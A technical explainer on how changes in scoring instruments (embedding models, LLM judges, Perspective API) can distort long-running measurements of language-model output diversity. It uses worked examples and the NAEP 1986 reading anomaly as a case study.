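# Drifting measurement instruments in long-running diversity audits of language models

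## What a diversity audit over model generations measures, and with what

A diversity audit repeatedly measures how varied a language model's outputs are. An auditor gives the same open-ended requests to every generation of the model (every release, or every round of training), computes a number from the answers, and tracks it over time. A falling number suggests that the outputs have become less varied, for example that the model's stories share more plots or its gift ideas overlap more. Comparing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors use other models to do it, and those models also get new releases.

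The best-known reason to run such an audit is model collapse. Text on the web increasingly comes from language models, and later models train on the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argued that this loop removes rare material first. In their simplest case, this happens even without a flaw in the learning algorithm. If a model is trained on M texts drawn from its predecessor, a kind of text with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average, so it may be missing from the training data, and in this simple case no later generation recovers it. They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on a standard text collection, had it write continuations for the whole collection, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. The models' predictions of the original test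 text got worse, though only slightly when each round kept a random tenth of the original data. Later work narrowed the claim. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that language models collapse when synthetic data replace the real data at each step, but not when the two accumulate together. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that several catastrophic scenarios are avoidable but that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

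Average error is a poor way to detect that loss, since it can hold steady while performance on rare cases gets worse. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, therefore measured the spread of outputs directly. They trained six generations of a 350-million-parameter model, each on the output of the one before, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Diversity fell over the generations, most clearly on creative tasks.

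Narrowing can also arise without any synthetic web text. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) examined open models whose developers had published intermediate training stages. The largest shift toward the answers that most other models give came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. To catch a future reversal, Parikh wants every release measured with the same unchanged public instrument.

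### One round of an audit

The auditor fixes a list of prompts that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a riddle. The audited generation answers each prompt several times, always at the same temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The instrument scores the set of answers to each prompt, and the auditor plots the average score over all prompts as one point on the chart. Each prompt is scored separately because a pool of answers to a hundred different questions would look varied even if the model gave each question the same answer every time.

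Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, produced a chart of this kind for the whole industry. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on 100 open-ended user requests and ten prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe or a hammer. For each prompt, they measured the distance between answers from different providers. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group of releases to below 0.40 in the latest. On the user requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

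Those figures use one answer per model and prompt, so they measure how alike different companies' models have become, not how much any single model repeats itself. An audit of one model's generations compares several answers from that model, using almost the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues scored every answer in their data with a single embedding model, an advantage that a long-running audit can easily lose.

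### Embeddings, semantic dispersion and the Vendi score

An embedding is the vector, typically several hundred numbers long, that an embedding model assigns to a text. Training pushes the model to give similar texts vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity expresses how far two vectors u and v agree in direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity matrix K is the n × n table of these values for all pairs of n outputs. Its diagonal entries are all 1 because each compares a text with itself.

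Semantic dispersion is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of different outputs, where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A set of identical outputs has dispersion 0, and a set of mutually perpendicular ones has dispersion 1. Guo and colleagues used this average distance for their semantic scores. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) gives a variant from molecular design that also counts each item's similarity to itself. Including these self-pairs multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n, which lowers every score by a tenth when there are ten outputs.

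Friedman and Dieng's own measure borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Divide K by n and take the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result, which describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they have an entropy like a set of probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of that entropy:

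$$VS=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

with 0 log 0 counted as 0. The two extremes are easy to check. If all n outputs are fully distinct, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every eigenvalue of K/n is then 1/n, the entropy is log n, and the score is n. If all n outputs are identical, K consists of ones throughout, K/n has a single eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is 1. In between, two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75.

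As the number of distinct outputs grows, dispersion levels off while the Vendi score keeps rising. Ten outputs that form five pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between pairs, have a dispersion of 0.89 and a Vendi score of 5. Ten fully distinct outputs have a dispersion of 1, only slightly higher, but a Vendi score of 10. Friedman and Dieng found a molecule generator that ranked among the most diverse models by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its molecules included clusters of exact or near duplicates.

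The two scores are still computed from the same similarity matrix, so an error in the similarities affects both. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) therefore treats agreement between its Vendi and dispersion results as expected, not as independent confirmation. Likewise, an auditor who plots both curves from one embedding model can't count their agreement as separate evidence that the similarities are right.

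The Vendi score also has a weakness for an audit whose main worry is the loss of rare outputs. Suppose that 100 answers consist of 97 copies of one joke and three unrelated jokes that occur once each. The score is 1.18. If the next generation loses all three rare jokes, it drops to 1.00, a small step for the loss of three quarters of the repertoire. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, generalise the formula with an order q:

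$$VS_q=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. The original score is the limit at q = 1, and lower orders give rare items more weight. At q = 0.1 the same 100 jokes score 3.25, so their disappearance would be hard to overlook on a chart.

### Judges and learned classifiers

A judge is a language model that receives a text and a written instruction to rate it, for instance for novelty on a scale from 1 to 5. In the simplest design, the point on the chart is the mean rating. Each rating describes a single text, whereas dispersion and the Vendi score describe a set. A model that wrote the same startling story every time could therefore earn high novelty ratings and have a dispersion of zero. To capture range, the prompt has to include other outputs as well. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*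 (2025) uses a prompt with two responses and has the judge decide whether a reader would learn much from the second that was not in the first.

How well a judge matches human opinion depends on the model behind it. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Three judge models then assessed the same pairs, using a description of what counts as a difference for each type of task. Rank correlation with the human majority was 0.90 to 0.94 for the judges and 0.78 for an embedding measure. On creative writing, the judges ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, though that comparison uses only 15 pairs.

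*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) scores diversity by sorting ten answers to a prompt into groups of equivalent answers and counting the groups. The sorting is done by a smaller language model, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-labelled pairs of answers to predict whether a user who had read one answer would gain from reading the other. On 100 further pairs, this classifier matched the human label 79% of the time.

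### What belongs to the instrument

Friedman and Dieng let users choose the Vendi score's similarity function so that the same formula can be applied to molecules, images and text. They warn that an oversensitive function makes every set look diverse. On their images, similarity between raw pixels tracked lightness and colour, while similarity between embeddings from an image classifier tracked features such as a cat's breed.

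With text, the choice of instrument can decide the finding. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the language models' essays, which is almost no difference. With an embedding model for writing style, the distances were 0.348 and 0.089. Both results can be right, since people and language models may cover the same content while the language models write in a more uniform style. Each number depends on both the essays and the embedding model used to measure them.

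An embedding model can also pick up features its user did not mean to measure. In a pilot for the census, Parikh computed embedding dispersion over free-form answers, and ernie-4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, its distance from the other models came from wordiness and formatting. When restricted to one-word answers, it was in the more conformist half of the models.

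Researchers have not settled on a common embedding model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for its Vendi scores and compares systems only under the same embedding model, because a score's absolute value depends on the embedding. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses text-embedding-3-small. The same score under these two embedding models need not mean equal variety.

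The embedding model or judge is only the most visible component. An instrument, in the sense that matters for a time series, is everything that turns a set of texts into a score:

| Component | With an embedding model | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The embedding model | The judge model |
| Prompt | Any instruction that precedes the text | The rating instruction, the scale, any examples |
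| Preprocessing | Removal of formatting, treatment of long texts | The same, plus the order of texts in the prompt |
| Sample size | Outputs per prompt | Outputs per prompt, ratings per output |
| Decoding settings | None | The judge's temperature and length limit |
| Formula | Similarity function, dispersion or Vendi score, order q | Mean rating, or share of ratings above a threshold |

Some of the less obvious entries have large effects. Most embedding models accept texts only up to a maximum length, and the software often cuts off the rest. Two long stories with the same opening and different endings can then receive the same vector. Su and colleagues' tool has an option to avoid this by splitting a long text into chunks, embedding each, and pooling the results. Switching that option on halfway through a series changes the instrument even if the embedding model stays the same. Sample size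 also matters, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs. A model that never repeated itself would score 10 with ten outputs per prompt and 20 with twenty.

The table does not include the prompts for the audited model or its sampling temperature. An auditor has to hold these constant as well, because they shape the texts before any scoring starts.

An instrument version is one exact configuration of all these components, and a change to any of them makes a new version. Instrument drift is the resulting change in the scores of unchanged texts. Suppose a chart shows a Vendi score of 6.1 for one generation and 5.2 for the next, and the auditor replaced the embedding model between the two. The audited model's outputs may have become less diverse, the new embedding model may place the same texts closer together, or both may have happened. The auditor cannot tell which from the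 two scores alone.

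## Telling a change in the outputs from a change in the instrument

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the standard glossary of measurement science, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Its third edition defines *instrumental drift* as a continuous or incremental change over time in the value an instrument shows, due to changes in the instrument's own properties. A kitchen scale drifts if its spring weakens, so that the same bag of flour seems to weigh a little more each year. The definition excludes changes in the quantity being measured and changes in known outside conditions that affect the reading, such as room temperature.

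That definition is too narrow for a diversity audit, where instrument drift includes sudden changes as well as gradual ones. An embedding model's weights stay the same until someone replaces them, and then every score can jump at once.

A jump on the chart, or a suspiciously flat line, can have several causes that call for different responses. One is an announced replacement, where the auditor decides to upgrade or the provider of the embedding model announces when it will retire the model. The auditor knows when the instrument version changed, and both versions are usually available for a while.

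In a silent change, the provider alters the model behind an unchanged name. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies harmful text. Users call a name ending in "latest", and OpenAI may change the model behind it. If it did, the auditor's log would show one instrument version instead of two.

An instrument can also become unsuitable without changing, because the texts change. Suppose an embedding model processes only the first 400 words of a text, and the audited model's stories grow from 300 words to 1,500. The instrument has not drifted, but the new stories' scores reflect only their openings. Rescoring the old stories would not reveal this, because their scores would stay the same. School testing has the same difficulty. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a tension between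 revising a national test to match current teaching and keeping it stable enough to measure change.

Finally, scores can vary between runs even when the instrument and the texts stay the same. A judge with a temperature above zero may rate a story 3 on one run and 4 on the next. This rerun noise averages out over many runs, whereas drift shifts the average. An auditor can estimate the noise by running one version of the instrument several times on the same texts.

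### Why two scores cannot settle the cause

Let S(v, g) be the score that instrument version v gives to the outputs of generation g. If the auditor scores generation 1 with version A and generation 2 with version B, the chart contains S(A,1) and S(B,2). The auditor cannot tell from these two numbers whether a change in the score came from the outputs or from the instrument.

1. A score depends on both the outputs and the instrument version, and both changed between the two points.

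2. The change on the chart is the sum of an output part and an instrument part:

$$S(B,2)-S(A,1)=\underbrace{[S(A,2)-S(A,1)]}_{\text{change in outputs}}+\underbrace{[S(B,2)-S(A,2)]}_{\text{change in instrument}}$$

The first bracket compares the two generations under version A. The second compares the two versions on the outputs of generation 2. The equation always holds, because S(A,2) cancels out.

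3. The auditor never measured S(A,2), and the two measured scores are compatible with any value of it.

4. Different values lead to different conclusions. Take S(A,1) = 40 and S(B,2) = 27. If S(A,2) is 40, the outputs did not lose any measured diversity and the new instrument caused the whole fall. If it is 27, the outputs caused the whole fall. If it is 45, the outputs became more diverse and the new instrument hid the improvement.

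So an analysis that uses only S(A,1) and S(B,2) must assume something about S(A,2). More data of the same kind won't remove this need. A longer list of prompts makes both measured scores more precise but leaves S(A,2) unknown. Scoring generations 3 and 4 with version B shows how the outputs changed after the switch but doesn't explain the jump at the switch. The auditor could estimate S(A,2) by extending the trend from earlier generations, but this assumes that the outputs kept changing as before, which is what the audit is supposed to find out.

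One further measurement is enough. If version A still runs, the auditor can apply it to the outputs of generation 2 and obtain S(A,2) directly. If version A is gone but the auditor stored the outputs of generation 1, version B can score those and give S(B,1). The same kind of equation then works through S(B,1) instead:

$$S(B,2)-S(A,1)=[S(B,1)-S(A,1)]+[S(B,2)-S(B,1)]$$

In crossed scoring, both versions of the instrument score the same archived outputs. An auditor who has lost both the old instrument and the old outputs can only rerun the prompts on generation 1, if it is still available.

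### A worked example

Suppose the auditor has both crossed scores as well as the two original ones:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Fall between generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Version B | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Gap between versions | 10 | 7 | |

The chart shows only a 13-point fall, from 40 to 27. Under version A, the outputs account for 6 points and the instrument for 7. Under version B, the outputs account for 3 and the instrument for 10. Both splits use correct measurements.

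They disagree because the two changes interact. Switching from A to B lowers the score of generation 1 by 10 points but that of generation 2 by only 7. If the switch had lowered both by 10, S(B,2) would be 24, both versions would show a fall of 6, and there would be only one way to split the total. Instead, the split depends on which change the auditor counts first. Counting the outputs first attributes 6 points to the outputs and 7 to the instrument, while counting the instrument first attributes 3 to the outputs and 10 to the instrument. The auditor could report the averages, 4.5 and 8.5, but averaging is only a convention for dividing the interaction and doesn't show how much of the fall the outputs caused.

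Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves at $2 and 10 litres of fuel at $1. A year later, bread still costs $2, fuel costs $2, and the household buys 12 loaves and 5 litres. The old basket has gone from $30 to $40, a rise of 33%. The new basket would have cost $29 at the old prices and costs $34 now, a rise of 17%. Both calculations use the same prices, but fuel has less weight in the second. The instrument version in an audit corresponds to the basket.

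The four scores also don't show why the interaction exists. Version B may simply use a narrower scale, so that the same loss of variety lowers its score by fewer points. The rule "half of A's score plus 10" converts 40 to 30 and 34 to 27 exactly. But version B may instead respond to different features of the texts. In that case the rule fits only by coincidence, since a straight line passes through any two points. Distinguishing these explanations requires scores on more sets of texts. Statistical linking, covered in a later section, depends on which explanation is right.

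Rerun noise can also produce a small interaction by chance. If each of the four scores has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the fall under one version has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard deviation is 2 points. An interaction of 3 points would therefore be weak evidence that the fall really differs between versions.

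The safest report for this example is that diversity fell by 6 points on version A's scale and by 3 on version B's. The 13-point drop on the chart mixes the two scales, so it should not appear as a decline in the model's outputs. If S(B,1) had been 26 instead of 30, version B would have shown a rise of 1 point, and the direction of the change, as well as its size, would have depended on the instrument.

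### The 1986 reading anomaly

This problem arose in American school testing in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of students since 1969. Its 1986 reading results suggested that, in only two years, performance had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18-year history, and that the investigation delayed publication by at least four months.

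A panel of experts blamed changes in the design and administration of the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel was not unanimous, because Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the declines were real. The headline results alone could not settle the disagreement, because NAEP had tested the students of 1984 under one set of conditions and the students of 1986 under another. It had S(A,1) and S(B,2), but not S(A,2) or S(B,1).

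In 1986, NAEP reused questions from its 1984 test but changed their order and the material around them. Zwick (1992) later wrote that the episode made NAEP much more cautious about such seemingly insubstantial changes. NAEP's technical documentation, in *Context Effects*, also lists time pressure among the conditions that can distort measurements of small changes.

To find out how much the test had contributed, NAEP used both the 1984 and the 1986 versions in its 1988 assessment. Comparable groups of students took the two versions in the same year, so any systematic gap between their results had to come from the test. NAEP could then correct the 1986 results for that gap. But it could not retest the students of 1986, so it had to assume that the gap it measured in 1988 had been the same two years earlier. In the terms of the worked example, this meant assuming no interaction. An auditor with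 stored outputs can avoid this assumption by running both instrument versions on those outputs.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the outcome. According to the summary in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the large declines probably came from a change in the instrument, the context of the questions, but a slight decline between 1984 and 1986 remained at all three ages. For 13-year-olds, the correction turned a slight rise into a slight fall. In 1988, students were back at their 1984 level. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again withheld the 1986 figures.

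The report ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." *Rethinking "Standardization" in Testing* (2025) still describes this as the general adage behind NAEP's practice. A change in a judge's prompt can have a similar effect. For example, a text the judge used to rate alone may get a different rating when it comes after nine others.

### The Perspective API

NAEP's staff knew what they had changed, but researchers who used Perspective API often did not know that anything had changed. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered this free online service since 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude or disrespectful language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Research teams generated texts with a language model, scored them with the service and published summary scores. Later teams compared new models with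 those published scores.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested whether such comparisons were sound. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that its creators had scored with Perspective by September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon's team rescored the same openings with Perspective. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

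Many of the new scores were clearly better. An opening that introduced Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, scored 0.87 in 2020 but 0.01 with the newer version. Other scores rose, and 232 openings newly counted as toxic. The largest increases were for obscene words and slurs that the earlier version had missed. Old and new scores can therefore be incomparable even when the instrument has improved.

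The effect on rankings was easiest to see in HELM, a public benchmark that scored each language model when it was added and then kept that score. Older entries could therefore have scores from an earlier version of Perspective than newer ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. A Microsoft model's share stayed at 9.6%, but it dropped two places because other models moved ahead of it. The benchmark was only about six months old, and its most recent entries did not change, as expected.

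The update also affected some methods more than others, which is an interaction in the sense of the worked example. UDDIA, a technique for making a model's output less toxic, had been published only months before. Its developers had taken the scores of competing techniques from a 2021 paper, so the comparison mixed scores from different dates. On rescoring, UDDIA's worst-case toxicity (the average over prompts of the highest score among 25 outputs) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than it had in the published comparison. A reader could not have predicted this just from knowing that the service had become more lenient, because a uniform correction would have left the relative positions unchanged.

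Rescoring only part of the material creates another mismatch. Researchers who use RealToxicityPrompts report separate results for toxic and harmless openings. Most kept the published labels for the openings but scored the models' continuations with the current service. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings too, measured toxicity rose, especially after toxic openings, so the older labels had made the models look less toxic than consistent scoring would. The rule that sorts texts into groups is also part of the instrument, and an auditor has to apply the same version throughout.

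Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users that it could not announce all of them. Users could not call an earlier version, so nobody outside the company could measure S(A,2). Pozzobon and colleagues could measure S(B,1) only because earlier teams had released the texts they had generated. They advised researchers to treat scores for unreleased texts as outdated.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They accept that it needed updates because slurs and coded language change, but they object that Jigsaw retrained the model without providing a changelog or a way to keep using a fixed version. They also cite evidence that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a researcher's model began to write longer answers,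 Perspective could therefore have left part of those answers unscored without the researcher knowing.

Researchers will soon be unable to compute even S(B,1). In Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw set 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and said it would not offer direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to give later classifiers a fixed baseline. The release includes record identifiers but not the texts. Users have to fetch those from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can run a new classifier on the texts that are still available and compare its scores with the archived ones. But unless Jigsaw releases the model, nobody outside the company will be able to get Perspective scores for the outputs of language models released after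 the shutdown.

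## What a new embedding model does to a diversity score

When an auditor replaces the embedding model and rescores the archived outputs of every generation, each text gets a new vector. This can change the similarity between any two texts, and therefore any dispersion or Vendi score. The scores drift when the new model changes the angles between vectors. If it only rotated all the old vectors together, the angles and both scores would stay the same.

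The damage to a diversity audit depends on how the new embedding model differs from the old one. The new model may place all texts closer together, which lowers every score but can leave comparisons between model generations intact. It may also respond to different features of the texts, so that a generation that looked more varied than its predecessor can look less varied.

### A component shared by all vectors

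Embedding models differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated texts. One model may give two unrelated stories a similarity of 0.1 and another 0.6. The simplest explanation is a shared component, a part of the vector that is the same for every text and so carries no information about how the texts differ.

Its effect is easy to calculate. Let two texts have embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ of length 1 and similarity s. Suppose the new embedding model adds the same vector c to every embedding, where c is perpendicular to all of them, and then rescales the results to length 1. By Pythagoras, each vector has a squared length of 1 + |c|² before rescaling. The new similarity is

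$$s'=\frac{(e_i+c)\cdot(e_j+c)}{1+|c|^2}=\frac{s+|c|^2}{1+|c|^2}$$

because the products of c with eᵢ and eⱼ are zero. If |c|² is 4/3, a similarity of 0.3 becomes 0.7 and a similarity of 0 becomes 0.57. Identical texts keep a similarity of 1.

For dispersion, the formula gives a simple result:

$$1-s'=\frac{1-s}{1+|c|^2}$$

The new model reduces every distance by the same factor, here 7/3. A set of 100 texts whose pairwise similarities are all 0.3 under the old model goes from a dispersion of 0.7 to 0.3. The dispersion of every other set falls in the same proportion, so generations keep their order, and a 10% decline under the old model is still a 10% decline under the new one.

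The Vendi score reacts more strongly. If n texts all have the same similarity s to each other, K/n has one large eigenvalue for what the texts have in common and n − 1 small, equal ones for their differences:

$$\lambda_1=\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n},\qquad \lambda_2=\dots=\lambda_n=\frac{1-s}{n}$$

With 100 texts and s = 0.3, the large eigenvalue is 0.307 and the other 99 are 0.007 each. With s = 0.7, they are 0.703 and 0.003. The scores are

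$$\exp(-0.307\log 0.307-99\cdot 0.007\log 0.007)\approx 44.8$$

$$\exp(-0.703\log 0.703-99\cdot 0.003\log 0.003)\approx 7.2$$

Anyone who reads the Vendi score as an effective number of distinct answers would conclude that this number had fallen by five sixths, even though the model's answers had not changed.

A shared component can even reverse the order of two Vendi scores. Suppose one set of ten outputs consists of five pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between pairs, while any two outputs in a second set of ten have a similarity of 0.5. Under the old model, the first set scores 5.0 and the second 5.3. After the addition of c, with |c|² = 4/3, the first scores 3.1 and the second 2.5. The second set scored higher under the old model because of nine small eigenvalues, which contribute little once the shared component dominates. Its dispersion is lower than the first set's both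 before the addition (0.50 against 0.89) and after it (0.21 against 0.38). Even in this mildest case, only the ranking by dispersion is certain to stay the same.

### Topic, style, language and length

Embedding models differ in what they respond to, and these differences affect some generations more than others, whereas a shared component affects all texts alike. Switching embedding models can therefore reverse the ranking by either score.

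Consider three generations that each produce 16 stories. Generation 1 covers four topics in four styles, with one story for every combination. Generation 2 has lost topics: it writes about a single topic in four styles, four stories in each. Generation 3 has recovered the topics but lost styles, so it covers four topics in a single style. Embedding model A gives a pair of stories 0.8 points of similarity for a shared topic and 0.2 for a shared style. Embedding model B gives 0.4 for a shared topic and 0.6 for a shared style. The dispersions are:

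| | Generation 1: four topics, four styles | Generation 2: one topic, four styles | Generation 3: four topics, one style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Under A, diversity collapses in generation 2 and largely recovers in generation 3. Under B, it falls in both generations. The Vendi scores of generations 2 and 3 also change order, from 1.8 and 3.8 under A to 3.3 and 2.6 under B. No order-preserving rule can convert A's dispersion scores into B's, because the order of generations 2 and 3 is reversed. The two models give identical scores for generation 1, so an auditor who compared them only on that generation would have had no warning of the disagreement.

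Real embedding models can differ this much. In Su and colleagues' comparison of human and language-model essays, dispersion was almost equal for the two groups under a model for meaning but very different under a model for style. The scale of the Vendi scores also changed. Human essays scored 89.0 and language-model essays 83.8 under the model for meaning, compared with 3.3 and 1.57 under the model for style. Switching between these two models would be an extreme choice for an audit, but two general-purpose embedding models can also weight topic and style differently without their documentation mentioning it.

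People also need to know which kind of variety to judge. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters pairs of image sets that differed in a known way. With four images per set, raters gave the intended answer 30% of the time when the question named no attribute and 82.5% of the time when it named the relevant one, such as the colour of the apples. An embedding model always weights such attributes in its own way, and replacing the model changes that weighting even though the auditor's stated question stays the same.

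An embedding model's language coverage matters if an audit includes prompts in several languages, or if a newer generation of the audited model starts to answer in a different one. An embedding model trained mostly on English may place Japanese texts close together because it distinguishes them poorly, even if a Japanese reader would find them varied. Replacing it with a model that covers Japanese better would then raise the Japanese scores and leave the English scores roughly unchanged.

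Text length matters most when the old and new embedding models have different input limits. For example, all-mpnet-base-v2 processes only the first 384 tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas BGE-M3 accepts 8,192. If the audited model's stories have grown longer than 384 tokens, switching to BGE-M3 includes their endings in the score for the first time. The scores of recent generations then change for a reason that does not apply to earlier generations with shorter stories.

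The effect can be small. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, cut answers to their first 500 characters and embedded them again with BGE-M3. The language models' answers had averaged 2,337 characters, so most lost much of their text. Yet dispersion rose only from 0.130 to 0.143 for the language models and from 0.273 to 0.277 for humans. The comparison is rough because the shortened version used ten of the 50 answers per prompt. Stories with formulaic openings could also behave differently.

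### Levels, gaps and rankings

Whether a diversity result still holds under a new embedding model depends on whether it relies on a level, a gap or a ranking. A level is a single score, such as a dispersion of 0.34. A gap is the difference between the scores of two sets measured with the same instrument version, and a ranking is only the order of those scores. A chart that joins scores from two instrument versions relies on levels. A statement that diversity fell by 0.05 relies on a gap, while a statement that it fell relies only on a ranking.

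Davey and colleagues ran the largest of the text comparisons described here. They had 23 open models answer 390 prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each, which produced 448,500 answers. For every prompt they also had about three answers by different people. They embedded everything with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with BGE-M3 and with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which shares its ancestry with one of the audited model families. For each prompt, they compared the average similarity among one model's answers with that among the human answers. Converted to dispersion, their results were:

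| Embedding model | One model's answers | Different people's answers | Gap | Rank of English among 13 languages by size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.200 | 2nd |
| BGE-M3 | 0.130 | 0.273 | 0.143 | 6th |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.134 | 0.334 | 0.200 | joint 7th |

The main finding, that people's answers varied more than a single model's, held in all 13 languages under all three embedding models. But switching from OpenAI's model to BGE-M3 would shrink the gap by more than a quarter, even if the texts stayed the same. The dispersion of human answers fell by 20% and that of the models' answers by 9%. A single shared component can't explain this, because it would have reduced both by the same percentage.

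Qwen3-Embedding reproduced the average gap from OpenAI's model to three decimal places, but the gaps for English and Basque shifted in opposite directions. The gap for English fell from 0.251 to 0.203, while the gap for Basque rose from 0.076 to 0.107. An auditor who checked only the average would have missed both changes and might have concluded that Qwen3-Embedding could replace OpenAI's model without harm.

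Davey and colleagues also ranked the 299 combinations of model and language by the size of the gap. The rankings under BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding had correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order. When languages were ranked, Basque always had the smallest gap, but for the other languages the rank correlations between embedding models were only 0.76 to 0.85. The claim that language models are narrower than people is therefore much safer than the claim that they are narrower in English than in Catalan.

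Work on Vendi scores shows a similar pattern. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether several copies of a language model give more uniform answers after criticising each other's drafts. They compared six ways of producing scientific ideas, including a direct request to one model, standard debate, and Creative-MAD, their own debate method meant to preserve variety. They computed Vendi scores for sets of five outputs under each of five embedding models.

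Creative-MAD's diversity score was 3.04 under all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 1.86 under bge-base-en-v1.5. Standard debate had the lowest score under MiniLM, 2.47, but that was still higher than any method scored under bge-base. The gap between Creative-MAD and standard debate was 0.57 under MiniLM and 0.23 under bge-base.

The rankings looked far more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 between MiniLM and the other four embedding models. Creative-MAD came first every time. But standard debate scored lower than the direct request under MiniLM (2.47 against 2.54) and higher under Qwen3-Embedding (2.36 against 2.33), so whether standard debate reduced diversity on this benchmark depended on the embedding model. Both differences are small, and repeated groups of five outputs in the main MiniLM results had standard deviations of about 0.05, so rerun noise may account for part of the reversal.

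A high rank correlation can also come mostly from easy comparisons. Creative-MAD was so far ahead that any reasonable embedding model would have put it first. Without it, the rank correlation between MiniLM and Qwen3-Embedding falls from 0.83 to 0.70.

Successive versions of a language model usually resemble the close comparisons more than the easy one, so a correlation of 0.93 across very different methods doesn't guarantee that a small decline between two releases will still be a decline when measured with a new embedding model.

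*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared BGE-M3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2 over 60 experimental conditions and found that they agreed closely, although Qwen3-Embedding deviated slightly more, mainly on diversity. Across the three models, the correlation between novelty scores and a judge's ratings was 0.68 to 0.70 for single responses and 0.90 to 0.92 for averages over whole conditions. An auditor can therefore expect a score averaged over a hundred prompts to be more stable than the score for any one of them.

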